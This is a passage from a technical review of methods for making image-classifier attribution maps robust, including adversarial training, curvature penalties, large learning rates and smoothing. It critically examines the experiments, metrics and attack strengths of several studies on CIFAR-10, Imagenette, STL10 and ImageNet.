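Most of the improvement in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06 points. The students saw no maps of perturbed images, so their ratings measure how convincing a single map looks, not how stable it is. They also saw no maps from Imagenette, where smoothing reduced accuracy the most, and it is not obvious that more trusted explanations make up for lower accuracy.

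### Same robust accuracy, different maps

If adversarial training stabilised explanations simply by making predictions robust, networks with the same robust accuracy should have similarly robust maps. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind Robust Attribution Regularization, tested this in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* Their attack perturbs one image so that its map resembles another image's map. They measure explanation robustness by the squared distance that remains between the two maps, so higher is better. On CIFAR-10, they chose 150 images from ten clusters, which gives 22,350 ordered pairs to attack.

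They first trained a small convolutional network with TRADES and varied the weight of its robustness term. Raising this weight from 0 to 10 increased robust accuracy from 0% to 34.9%. The distance remaining after the attack also rose, from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are linked, because the distance before the attack had grown from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack removed 40% of the distance at weight 0 and 38% at weight 10, so it was almost equally effective against both networks.

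Chen, Huang and colleagues then tried to change the maps without changing robust accuracy. They trained with the loss

ℓ(x_adv) + λ‖map(x + ζ) − map(x)‖²

where x_adv is an image perturbed to cause a wrong prediction and ζ is random noise. With λ = 50,000, training penalises changes in the map. With λ = −3,000, it rewards them. The maps multiply each pixel's gradient by its value, a method known as Gradient × Input. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

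| Network | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Distance before | Distance after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0 | 64.9% | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Small network | 50,000 | 64.9% | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Small network | −3,000 | 64.6% | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68% |
| ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67% |
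| ResNet-18 | −3,000 | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52% |

In the small network, the final distance varied by a factor of six while robust accuracy stayed within half a point. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of this measure of explanation robustness.

On this measure, the networks trained to keep their maps steady come out as the least robust, because their maps were close together from the start. Chen, Huang and colleagues observed that these networks spread attribution over many pixels, while those with a negative λ concentrated it on a few. Concentrated maps tend to be further apart. For example, the squared distance between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is 2, while the squared distance between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. Sparser maps therefore score higher even if an attack can move them just as easily. The last column removes much of this effect. The differences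 in the small network almost disappear there, and rewarding unstable maps looks harmful in ResNet-18.

Their Hessian analysis also found less curvature with a positive λ, which by the usual definition should make maps more stable. The paper's introduction describes the flattened networks as having less robust explanations, but its conclusion says that flattening improves explanation robustness. The experiment is good evidence that training can change maps a great deal at a fixed robust accuracy, but not that a more stable map is easier to attack.

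The separation is also less clear in other settings. In ResNet-18, a negative λ lowered clean accuracy by 28 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a positive λ raised the small network's robust accuracy from 74.0% to 86.8%. Both figures are higher than the corresponding clean accuracies of 62.9% and 69.9%, which should be impossible, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The attack on predictions evidently missed many perturbations that would have worked.

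### Does the attribution method explain the difference?

Grad-CAM may be an unusually easy method to protect on the network that Hahnemann and colleagues used. ResNet20 averages each of its last feature maps over the image and passes these averages to a single linear layer. The score for a class is therefore

y = b + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ vₖAₖ(i, j)

where vₖ are the weights of the linear layer, b is a constant and Z is the number of cells in each feature map. The gradient of y with respect to every cell of Aₖ is vₖ/Z, whatever the image is. If the program reads the feature maps just before the averaging, the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU is (1/Z) Σₖ vₖAₖ, and its cells add up to y − b.

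The map therefore splits the class score by region. It changes only if the features change, whereas a vanilla-gradient map can change whenever the network's slope does. Adversarial training makes perturbations less likely to change the features in ways that affect the score, so it makes sense that it would also steady these maps. The training does not rule out changes that cancel between regions, but those seem to have been rare in the KIT experiments. Hahnemann and colleagues say the reasons for their result remain unclear.

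Gradient-based maps leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues' explanation-aware method beat adversarial training on both top-k intersection and clean accuracy. The KIT result is consistent with this because it concerns a coarser kind of map and a different measure.

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) also found, on a much larger scale, that the attribution method matters. It compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five networks on ImageNet, testing whether their maps highlighted the object that people had marked in each photograph. Adversarial training significantly improved gradient-based maps, including Integrated Gradients, but made no significant difference to Grad-CAM. The study supports the distinction between methods only indirectly, because it tested what the maps highlighted rather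 than how stable they were under attack.

In the same study, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 56.3%, and the other four networks lost between 11 and 21 points. Someone who already needs robust predictions may get steadier Grad-CAM maps with no additional trade-off. But a 20-point drop is a lot to give up for stable explanations alone, and a method that still computes the classification loss on clean images is a better place to start.

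## Can explanations be stabilised without losing accuracy or time?

Mehrpanah and colleagues train networks on clean images with the ordinary classification loss, but use a learning rate close to the largest at which training still works. They call this implicit curvature regularisation (ICR), because the large steps should keep curvature low without a penalty term. On Imagenette, ICR improved both accuracy and explanation stability, and took about as long as ordinary training.

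### Large steps cannot settle in sharp minima

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of images and subtracts η times this gradient from the weights. The number η is the learning rate. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and its loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature with respect to the weight, not to a pixel. The gradient is hθ, so each update multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h = 100 and η = 0.005, θ halves at every update and approaches the minimum at zero. If η = 0.5, each update multiplies θ by −49, so the weight moves further and further away. Training converges only if

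h < 2/η

Mehrpanah and colleagues compare two learning rates for ResNet-50, 0.005 and 0.5. The limit is 400 at the lower rate and 4 at the higher rate.

Large networks tend to reach this limit during training. According to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights stays close to 2/η when every update uses all the training images. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) extends an earlier explanation of why training doesn't diverge there. In that explanation, once the curvature passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth along the most curved direction by growing amounts. Large swings push the weights towards flatter parts of the loss surface, after which the swings shrink and the curvature starts to rise again.

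With small batches, the curvature settles below 2/η. Liao and colleagues derive the gap as ηβσ²/(4α), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the most curved direction, α is how strongly training raises the curvature, and β is how strongly the swings lower it. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, which widen the gap. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that a different quantity, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, stays around 2/η whatever the batch size. Comparisons of learning rates should keep the batch size fixed because it also affects the final curvature.

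The proof for attribution maps uses a related result from Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Take a network with one weight that fits every training image perfectly, and move the weight by a small amount δ. An update on one random image turns δ into (1 − ηg²)δ, where g is the gradient of the network's output for that image. The average of δ² does not grow only if

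η × average of g⁴ ≤ 2 × average of g²

The average of g⁴ is at least the square of the average of g², so the average of g² is at most 2/η. Wu and Su prove the same bound for any number of weights, with g² replaced by the squared length of the gradient.

### From weights to pixels

Attribution maps depend on gradients with respect to pixels, so a second inequality has to connect the two. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image x by a table of weights W, and let a be the gradient of a class score z with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient with respect to W then has length ‖a‖‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖‖a‖. Together these give

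(‖x‖²/‖W‖²) · ‖∂z/∂x‖² ≤ ‖∂z/∂W‖²

Every later layer has a similar inequality. Adding them up gives c(x)‖∂z/∂x‖² ≤ ‖∂z/∂θ‖², where θ now stands for all the weights and

c(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁‖² / (‖θₗ‖² ‖∂hₗ₋₁/∂x‖²)

Here hₗ₋₁ is the input to layer l, and θₗ is that layer's weights. If c is about the same for all images, the average squared length of the pixel gradient is at most 2/(ηc). Mehrpanah and colleagues approximate the input curvature by the product of the gradient with itself, so a bound on the gradient's length also bounds the curvature.

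This approximation is a weak point. A linear classifier's map is perfectly stable however long its gradient is, so shorter gradients do not guarantee a lower attribution sensitivity (R). Mehrpanah and colleagues ignore the rest of the Hessian because a converged network gives the predicted class a probability p close to 1. But with two classes, the part they keep shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p) and the part they drop in proportion to 1 − p, so high confidence does not make the dropped part smaller relative to the part they keep.

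### Three assumptions

The proposition assumes that training uses a constant learning rate η and has nearly converged to a minimum where SGD is stable. It also assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to weights and pixels, and that c(x) does not fall as η rises. Without this last condition, raising η a hundredfold could cut c(x) a hundredfold and leave the bound on the pixel gradients unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this condition on a three-layer network for MNIST and found that c(x) rose with η, most clearly late in training.

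Even if all three assumptions hold, lowering the upper limit on curvature does not prove that the curvature itself falls. Suppose c = 1 and the limit falls from 400 to 4. The curvature could rise from 1 to 3 and stay within the limit throughout. According to the proof, the gap between limit and curvature shrinks as the learning rate grows, but it also shrinks in this example, from 399 to 1. The conclusion follows only if the curvature stays reasonably close to its limit, which is an empirical question.

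Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the result as an average trend that need not hold for any two particular networks. They say it does not cover early training, highly unstable training or adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. They also expect smaller gains when a network does much worse on new images than on its training images.

Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments depart from the theory in several ways. Wu and Su's proof assumes squared loss, batches of one image and a perfect fit to the training data. Mehrpanah and colleagues let the learning rate decay slowly, stopped training at a chosen loss and used Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Support for ICR therefore comes mainly from experiments, although the departures may not matter much, since higher learning rates lowered R well before convergence on MNIST.

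### Seven training methods on Imagenette

The main comparison covers ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and combines information across them. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured R for vanilla-gradient maps on 500 images per network, computing the maps from log-probabilities rather than class scores.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 R | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 R | Training time |
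|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Ordinary |
| Smooth activation before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Ordinary |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Ordinary |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | About 4 times |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | About 4 times |
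| Large learning rate (ICR) | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Ordinary |

On ResNet-50, ICR matched the stability of the explicit penalty and came within a point of its accuracy in about a quarter of the time. Only the activation swap after training gave a lower R, but it reduced the ten-class accuracy to chance. ICR also lowered R for other kinds of map, from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM and from 0.10 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients.

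The table gives little evidence about adversarial training at its usual strength, because the perturbation limit for ResNet-50 was only 0.0001, compared with 0.031 in Hahnemann and colleagues' experiments. Such a weak attack explains why adversarial training did not reduce accuracy here, and perhaps also why it stabilised vanilla-gradient maps less than ICR did.

### A separate learning rate for the transformer's head

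A single large learning rate made the transformer's training unstable. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to the classifier head, the final linear layer that turns features into class scores. The gradient of a class score with respect to the head's weights is the feature vector, so the curvature of the loss grows with the squared length of that vector. Transformers tend to produce long feature vectors. For example, if a two-class head with one weight vector receives a feature vector of squared length 100 and gives each class a probability of 50%, the curvature is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Training is stable up to a curvature of 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and up to 200 at a rate of 0.01.

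They therefore trained the head at a learning rate of 0.01 and the rest of the network at 0.1. They say the head keeps the baseline rate, but their list of settings gives that rate as 0.001. They used the same ten-to-one ratio in all their experiments, so they did not need to tune it separately.

The transformer gained 6 points of accuracy, but its maps had little room to improve. An R of 0.11 is an angle of about 6 degrees, and 0.07 is about 4 degrees. The benefit applies to gradient-based maps, but often not to maps made from the transformer's attention weights.

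### How much of the gain comes from the baseline?

The baseline's learning rate for ResNet-50 was 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.5 used for ICR. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a rate below the edge of stability because several of the other methods diverged at higher rates and they wanted a common setting. This is reasonable for comparing those methods with each other, but it poorly represents ordinary practice, in which people tune the learning rate for accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two rates by validation accuracy would have picked 0.5. The 6-point gain in accuracy is therefore better attributed to the baseline's low learning rate than to stabilising explanations.

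The gain in stability is more interesting, because tuning for accuracy may miss it. When Mehrpanah and colleagues varied the learning rate, R fell gradually as the rate rose, even where accuracy hardly changed. Two networks with the same accuracy can thus have quite different maps. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline learning rate, and someone who already trains at a fairly high rate will see a smaller drop than the one from 0.61 to 0.10. R also rose again at excessively large rates, so the highest possible rate isn't always best.

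*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) supports a similar view, though it studies a different problem. It finds that large learning rates make networks rely less on misleading patterns in the training data, and recommends well-chosen basic settings as strong baselines for new methods. By this standard, the Imagenette comparison should have used the best learning rate for each method. The explicit penalty reached 84% at the low rate and might have done better at a rate chosen for it. The same doubt applies to older studies of explanation-aware training if their ordinary networks used low learning rates.

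Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network when its training loss reached a set threshold. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the baseline cannot be less stable just from fitting the training images more closely. But the networks may have stopped short of their best accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary Imagenette network, trained under different settings, reached 96.3% accuracy, and nobody has shown that a network this accurate would have an R of 0.10. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained every network from random weights, whereas many users start from a pretrained network, and left pretrained transformers and the full ImageNet dataset to future work.

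### Was the attack strong enough?

Random perturbations should give a lower R than an attack of the same size. They did for the baseline, where R was 0.23 under random perturbations and 0.61 under attack. For ICR the order was reversed, with 0.15 under random perturbations and 0.10 under attack. The same reversal occurred with the explicit penalty and with the smooth activation chosen before training. Unless the random perturbations were larger, the attack must have missed harmful perturbations on the more stable networks.

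The attack's settings may explain this. It took 10 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 1, so if each step has a length of 0.01, it could cover only a tenth of the permitted distance. ICR reduced R by about a third under random perturbations, much less than the five-sixths measured under the attack.

The radius is also small. Mehrpanah and colleagues rescaled pixel values to a standard deviation of 1 and measured perturbations by their length. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changes each value by 0.0026 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is about a quarter of the brightness range, this change is 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The common limit of 8 per value is about 50 times larger. The Imagenette results are so far evidence of stability against very small perturbations, and a stronger attack at the common limit would be a useful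 next test.

### Smooth activations chosen before training

Replacing ReLU with softplus before training also adds no passes through the network. Unlike replacing it afterwards, this lets the weights adapt to the new function. With β = 1, softplus lowered ResNet-50's R to 0.10, the same as ICR. Accuracy was 75%, two points below the baseline, but the reported spread of 5 points makes this difference uncertain.

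The theory suggests that R should rise steadily with β, but Mehrpanah and colleagues found an unexplained loss of stability at β = 7. Common ways of setting a network's initial weights were designed for ReLU, which may make softplus networks less accurate. Subtracting log(2)/β from each softplus, the correction for drift described earlier, might recover part of any lost accuracy.

Transformers have less to gain from switching to a smooth activation because they normally use GELU, which is already smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues gave their baseline transformer ReLU to measure the effect of switching to GELU, which lowered R from 0.11 to 0.07 and accuracy from 67% to 63%. Both smooth-activation networks were trained at the baseline's low learning rate, so the main comparison does not show whether a higher rate would restore their accuracy.

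### Explanations that follow a flipped image

An explanation should also stay consistent under some visible changes to the image. If a photograph is mirrored, its attribution map should be mirrored too. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes pretrained networks towards this goal.

The maps come from a search instead of a gradient. The program divides an image into 16 regions, starts from a black picture and reveals one region at a time. It picks the region that most increases a score that is higher for regions that support the predicted class and whose removal weakens it. The search stops when the revealed regions alone produce a class score of 0.7 for the predicted class. The result is an ordered list of regions.

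Training then mirrors the image and the list. At each step, the mirrored region from the list should score higher than every other candidate by at least a margin δ. If δ is 0.1, the listed region scores 0.60 and another candidate scores 0.55, that candidate adds 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.05 to the penalty. A second term penalises the network if the full mirrored list doesn't reach the stopping score. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently using a fairly small area.

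On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the results were as follows. GC and CGC are earlier methods that align gradient-based maps.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability under flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | GC | 91.94% | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | Region search | 93.32% | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/16 | Baseline | 92.18% | 0.15 |
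| ViT-L/16 | Region search | 91.91% | 0.23 |

The accuracy loss on ViT-B/16 is 0.28 points, or 14 images if the test set has the usual 50 per class. Even this loss may be larger than necessary, since a tenth of the penalty weight gave 93.46% accuracy and a stability of 0.29. The advantage over GC and CGC is harder to judge, because Jiao and colleagues trained those methods with four times the learning rate they used for their own.

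With the penalty, an epoch on ImageNet took 5.4 hours on one A100, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. To keep the time down, the program applied the penalty only once every 20 updates. Fine-tuning lasted two epochs, so the penalty added less than six hours in total. CGC took as long per epoch but needed 64 GB of memory instead of 39 GB, because it differentiates through gradients.

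The stability score can rise even when the two explanations agree less. It is the area shared by the explanations divided by their combined area, after mirroring one of them back. If the combined area exceeds two-thirds of the image, the score is multiplied by the share of the image left over. Suppose each explanation covers 55% of the image and their overlap covers 40%. Their combined area is 70%, so the penalty reduces the score from 0.57 to 0.17. If each covers 24% and their overlap covers 10%, the score is higher, at 0.26, because no penalty applies.

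This could account for part of the improvement. The baseline's explanations covered 55% of the image on average, while the regularised network's covered between 24% and 37%, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. Reporting the overlap without the penalty would show whether it does. Jiao and colleagues also measured stability with the same search method and kind of flip they used in training, so the result may not extend to other maps. The preprint still contains editing notes, and its figures may change.

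### Averaging maps after training

SmoothGrad doesn't retrain the classifier, so accuracy stays the same. It adds random noise to an image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Each explanation therefore needs one gradient calculation per copy. With 50 copies, that takes 100 passes through the network instead of 2. It would take about 1.4 million explanations to reach the 135 million passes that IG-NORM needed for training on MNIST. Averaging therefore adds little computation for someone who inspects a few hundred predictions, but a lot for a service that explains every prediction it makes.

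## When does a robustness score fail to carry over to another dataset?

The curvature penalty made attribution maps more stable on Imagenette but less stable on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette with ResNet-50, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it lowered the attribution sensitivity (R) of vanilla-gradient maps from 0.61 to 0.11. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, it raised R from 0.35 to 0.57. Sharpness-aware minimisation also lowered R on Imagenette, from 0.61 to 0.30, but raised it on CIFAR-10, from 0.35 to 0.45.

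They also tested the methods on STL10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs in ten classes with only 5,000 labelled training images. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer. The table gives R for vanilla-gradient maps:

| Training | STL10, ResNet-34 | STL10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Smooth activation before training | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
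| Smooth activation after training | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Large learning rate (ICR) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

On STL10, most methods barely helped the small transformer, and two made its maps less stable. Only adversarial training and ICR lowered R in all six combinations of dataset and network, including the two on Imagenette, but ICR's reduction ranged from 84% for ResNet-50 on Imagenette to 6% for the transformer on STL10.

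The choice of test images can't explain the reversals. Each value is an average over 500 images, and the penalty's 0.22 increase on CIFAR-10 is about 11 times its standard error. The starting weights may still have contributed, because the significance tests compare results across images rather than across repeated training runs.

Results also depend on the attribution method. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ICR lowered R for Grad-CAM from 0.27 to 0.08 but raised it for Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. On Imagenette, ICR halved R for Integrated Gradients.

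Mehrpanah and colleagues compare the accuracy of these methods only on Imagenette, where adding the smooth activation after training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to chance. The R of 0.02 for the same change on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from a network that no longer classifies properly.

### The network changed with the dataset

Each of these comparisons changes more than the dataset. The ResNet has 50 layers on Imagenette, 34 on STL10 and 18 on CIFAR-10. The transformer also shrinks, and some training settings differ. For example, the perturbation limit in adversarial training was ten times larger for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 than for ResNet-50 on Imagenette. This may be why adversarial training beat ICR on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette.

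The settings may also explain ICR's weak result on STL10. For most of the transformer's weights, the large learning rate was 100 times the baseline rate on Imagenette, but only twice the baseline rate on STL10 (0.1 compared with 0.05). The STL10 result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small training set, which kept transformers from converging reliably. Both factors could have contributed.

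The network can matter even when the dataset stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the curvature penalty hurt ResNet-18 but lowered the transformer's R from 0.29 to 0.22. This comparison is confounded too, because the penalty's weight was a hundredth as large for the transformer as for ResNet-18, and the transformer trained at a much lower learning rate than its baseline.

A method's gain over ordinary training may carry over better than its score. Sarkar and colleagues list two ordinarily trained networks on Flower whose top-k intersection scores differ by 30 points, but their method improved on both by similar amounts, 61 and 57 points.

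### How a curvature penalty can make maps less stable

The penalty adds λ times the squared length of the gradient to the loss, while R depends only on the gradient's direction. Suppose a gradient has a length of 10 and a perturbation moves it by 2 at a right angle. The map turns by 11 degrees, which gives an R of 0.20. If the penalty shortens the gradient to 2 and the movement to 1, the map turns by 27 degrees and R rises to 0.46, so the map's direction is less stable even though the unnormalised map moves half as far.

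This could happen more easily on small images if λ stays the same, as it did for the two ResNets on Imagenette and CIFAR-10. A classifier for 32 × 32 images can be applied to 224 × 224 images by first averaging each block of 7 × 7 pixels. Each large-image pixel then has 1/49 of the original gradient, and there are 49 times as many pixels, so the squared length of the gradient is 49 × (1/49)², or 1/49 of what it was. With the same λ, the penalty on the same classifier is therefore 49 times as large on the small images.

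Nobody has shown that this caused the reversal. One could test this by reducing λ on CIFAR-10 and checking whether R falls below the baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched over settings but prioritized accuracy when choosing among them, so the λ they chose may not be the one that gives the most stable maps.

### The same perturbation is larger on a smaller image

The attack on the maps also used the same limit everywhere, a perturbation of length 1. After standardisation, the colour values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an image with n values has a typical length of √n. A perturbation of length 1 is therefore a larger share of a small image:

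| Dataset | Colour values | Typical image length | Perturbation as a share of image length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 1.8% |
| STL10 | 27,648 | 166 | 0.60% |
| Imagenette | 150,528 | 388 | 0.26% |

The block-averaging classifier averages blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, which shortens a perturbation by at least a factor of seven. A perturbation of length 1 on the large image therefore reaches the underlying classifier with a length of at most 1/7. To be as strong as the CIFAR-10 attack, the Imagenette attack would need a length of 7.

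A limit on each colour value, such as 8 out of 255, avoids this particular problem. If every pixel in a block changes by 8, the average changes by 8 too.

The difference in attack strength makes R hard to compare across datasets, but it does not explain why the ordinary network had a higher R on Imagenette, where the attack was relatively weaker. It also does not directly explain the reversals, because the baseline and regularised networks faced the same attack within each dataset.

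A difference in perturbation length could explain conflicting rankings only if the ranking of two networks depends on that length. For example, suppose an ordinary network's attribution map turns by 20 degrees per unit of length, while a regularised network's map stays still up to a length of 0.5 and then turns abruptly by 60 degrees. At a length of 1/7, the ordinary map has turned by about 3 degrees and the regularised one not at all. At a length of 1, they have turned by 20 and 60 degrees, so the ranking is reversed. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the overall trends stay the same under different attack settings, which makes such a reversal less likely.

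### Equal top-k scores can mean different things

Top-k intersection depends on image size partly because unrelated maps overlap by chance. If the k highest-scoring pixels in each of two maps are scattered at random among n pixels, the maps share a fraction k/n of their top-k pixels on average. With k = 100, this chance level is 12.8% for a 28 × 28 MNIST image. With k = 1,000, it is 2.0% for a 224 × 224 photograph but would be about 98% for a 32 × 32 image.

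Rescaling the score s so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 makes the difference visible:

corrected score = (s − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

Removing the effect of k/n changes a top-k intersection of 20% to 0.08 for the MNIST image and 0.18 for the photograph. However, a top pixel that moves to a neighbouring position still counts as completely lost.

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues proposed a locality-sensitive version of top-k intersection that includes near misses. It counts a top pixel in one map as matched if the other map has a top pixel within w positions of it, including diagonally. If every top pixel is isolated and moves one position to the right, ordinary top-k intersection falls to 0%, while the new measure with w = 1 stays at 100%. For Integrated Gradients maps of ordinary networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using w = 1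 raised the score under attack from about 40% to over 90%.

Part of this rise comes from a higher chance level. With 100 top pixels placed at random in a 28 × 28 image, about 69% have a match within one pixel in an unrelated map. Corrected for chance, the increase from 40% to 90% becomes one from 0.31 to 0.68. Many of the changes were local, but the uncorrected scores make the maps look more stable than they are.

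The attacks may also have been poorly suited to the new measure. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to lower the locality-sensitive score directly, it became weaker even on that score. They conclude that attacking such measures may need fundamentally different ideas. A high score could therefore be partly due to the lack of a good attack.

A survey asked people to compare attribution maps for flower photographs, and 70% of the results were counted as agreeing with the new measure and 30% with top-k intersection. But the 70% includes people who said the maps were different but could relate both to the image, and people who preferred the map of the perturbed image. The survey therefore gives only weak evidence that the measure matches human judgement.

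### Does adversarial training help less on larger datasets?

Kamath and colleagues also report that adversarial training made attributions more robust on small datasets, but that this advantage disappeared on larger ones. Their main evidence is a comparison of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. It uses noise that raises or lowers pixels at random, not an attack. The table gives the share of top pixels that matched exactly or within three pixels:

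| Attribution method | Exact, ordinary | Exact, adversarial | Within 3 pixels, ordinary | Within 3 pixels, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 38.3% | 17.3% | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26.4% | 19.5% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 29.1% | 55.7% | 76.4% | 97.5% |

Adversarial training loses its advantage for vanilla gradients but nearly doubles the exact score for DeepLIFT. For Integrated Gradients, whether it has an advantage depends on whether near misses count. The abstract's general statement is therefore too strong. The main comparison of training methods on the small datasets used an attack designed to displace the top pixels, so the type of perturbation changed along with the dataset.

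Chen, Huang and colleagues ran a broader test, using the same two network designs on five datasets. Their attack is meant to make one image's map resemble another's. The table, which I calculated from their results, gives the share of the original distance between the two maps that remained after the attack, so higher values mean the attack was less effective.

| Dataset | Small network, ordinary | Small network, adversarial | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, adversarial |
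|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68% | 71% | 54% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 41% | 44% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 66% | 39% | 68% |
| TinyImageNet | 66% | 71% | 47% | 75% |

With ResNet-18, adversarial training helped on every dataset, and the benefit did not shrink on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. With the small network, it helped slightly on four datasets and hurt on CIFAR-10. The choice of network seems to matter at least as much as the size of the dataset.

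This does not settle the question for full ImageNet. TinyImageNet's images are much smaller, and the ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 28% of them correctly. Chen, Huang and colleagues report similar results on ImageNet, which at least gives no sign of a sudden change. Hahnemann and colleagues' finding that adversarial training is usually enough comes from CIFAR-10 alone, so it needs the same kind of test.

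### Training images and classes

A "larger" dataset can have more images, larger images or more classes. Imagenette has larger images than CIFAR-10 but only about 9,500 training images, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000. The curvature penalty failed on CIFAR-10, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to explain the reversal.

A shortage of training images is more plausible on STL10, which has only 500 labelled ones per class. A network's function can be smooth around its training images and still bend sharply around new ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues report this in a modified transformer, where ICR reduced curvature on the STL10 training images but did not reliably stabilise the maps of test images. Measuring R on both sets of images would show whether a network failed to learn stable maps or learned them only for the training images.

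More classes can make a map less stable if it shows the gradient of a log-probability, as the maps of Mehrpanah and colleagues do. For a predicted class i, the gradient of the negative log-probability is

Σₖ pₖwₖ − wᵢ

where pₖ is the probability of class k and wₖ is the gradient of its score. Suppose all the scores are linear, so that these gradients never change. With two classes, the map always points along the difference between the two gradients and cannot turn.

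With three classes, the attribution map can change direction when only the class probabilities change. Suppose the predicted class has a gradient of (0, 0) and the other two have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a perturbation changes the probabilities of these two from 6% and 4% to 4% and 6%, the map changes from (0.06, 0.04) to (0.04, 0.06), a turn of 23 degrees. ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave much more room for such shifts than Imagenette's ten.

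Imagenette, STL10 and CIFAR-10 all have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain the reversals between them. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 gives a rough check of the effect of class count, because the two have the same image size and number of training images. In the results of Chen, Huang and colleagues, the benefit of adversarial training for ResNet-18 was nearly the same on both datasets, while the small network had a loss on CIFAR-10 and a small gain on CIFAR-100.

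### Stable gradient maps do not guarantee stable attention maps

A result can also fail to carry over when users explain the same network with another kind of map. In each layer, a vision transformer combines information from all the image patches using attention weights. Attention maps display these weights, which normally come from the softmax function:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is a learned matching score for patch i. The weights sum to 1. Their entropy, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, is 0 when one patch has all the weight and reaches its maximum when all patches have equal weight. For ViT-B/16 with 196 patches, the maximum is about 5.28.

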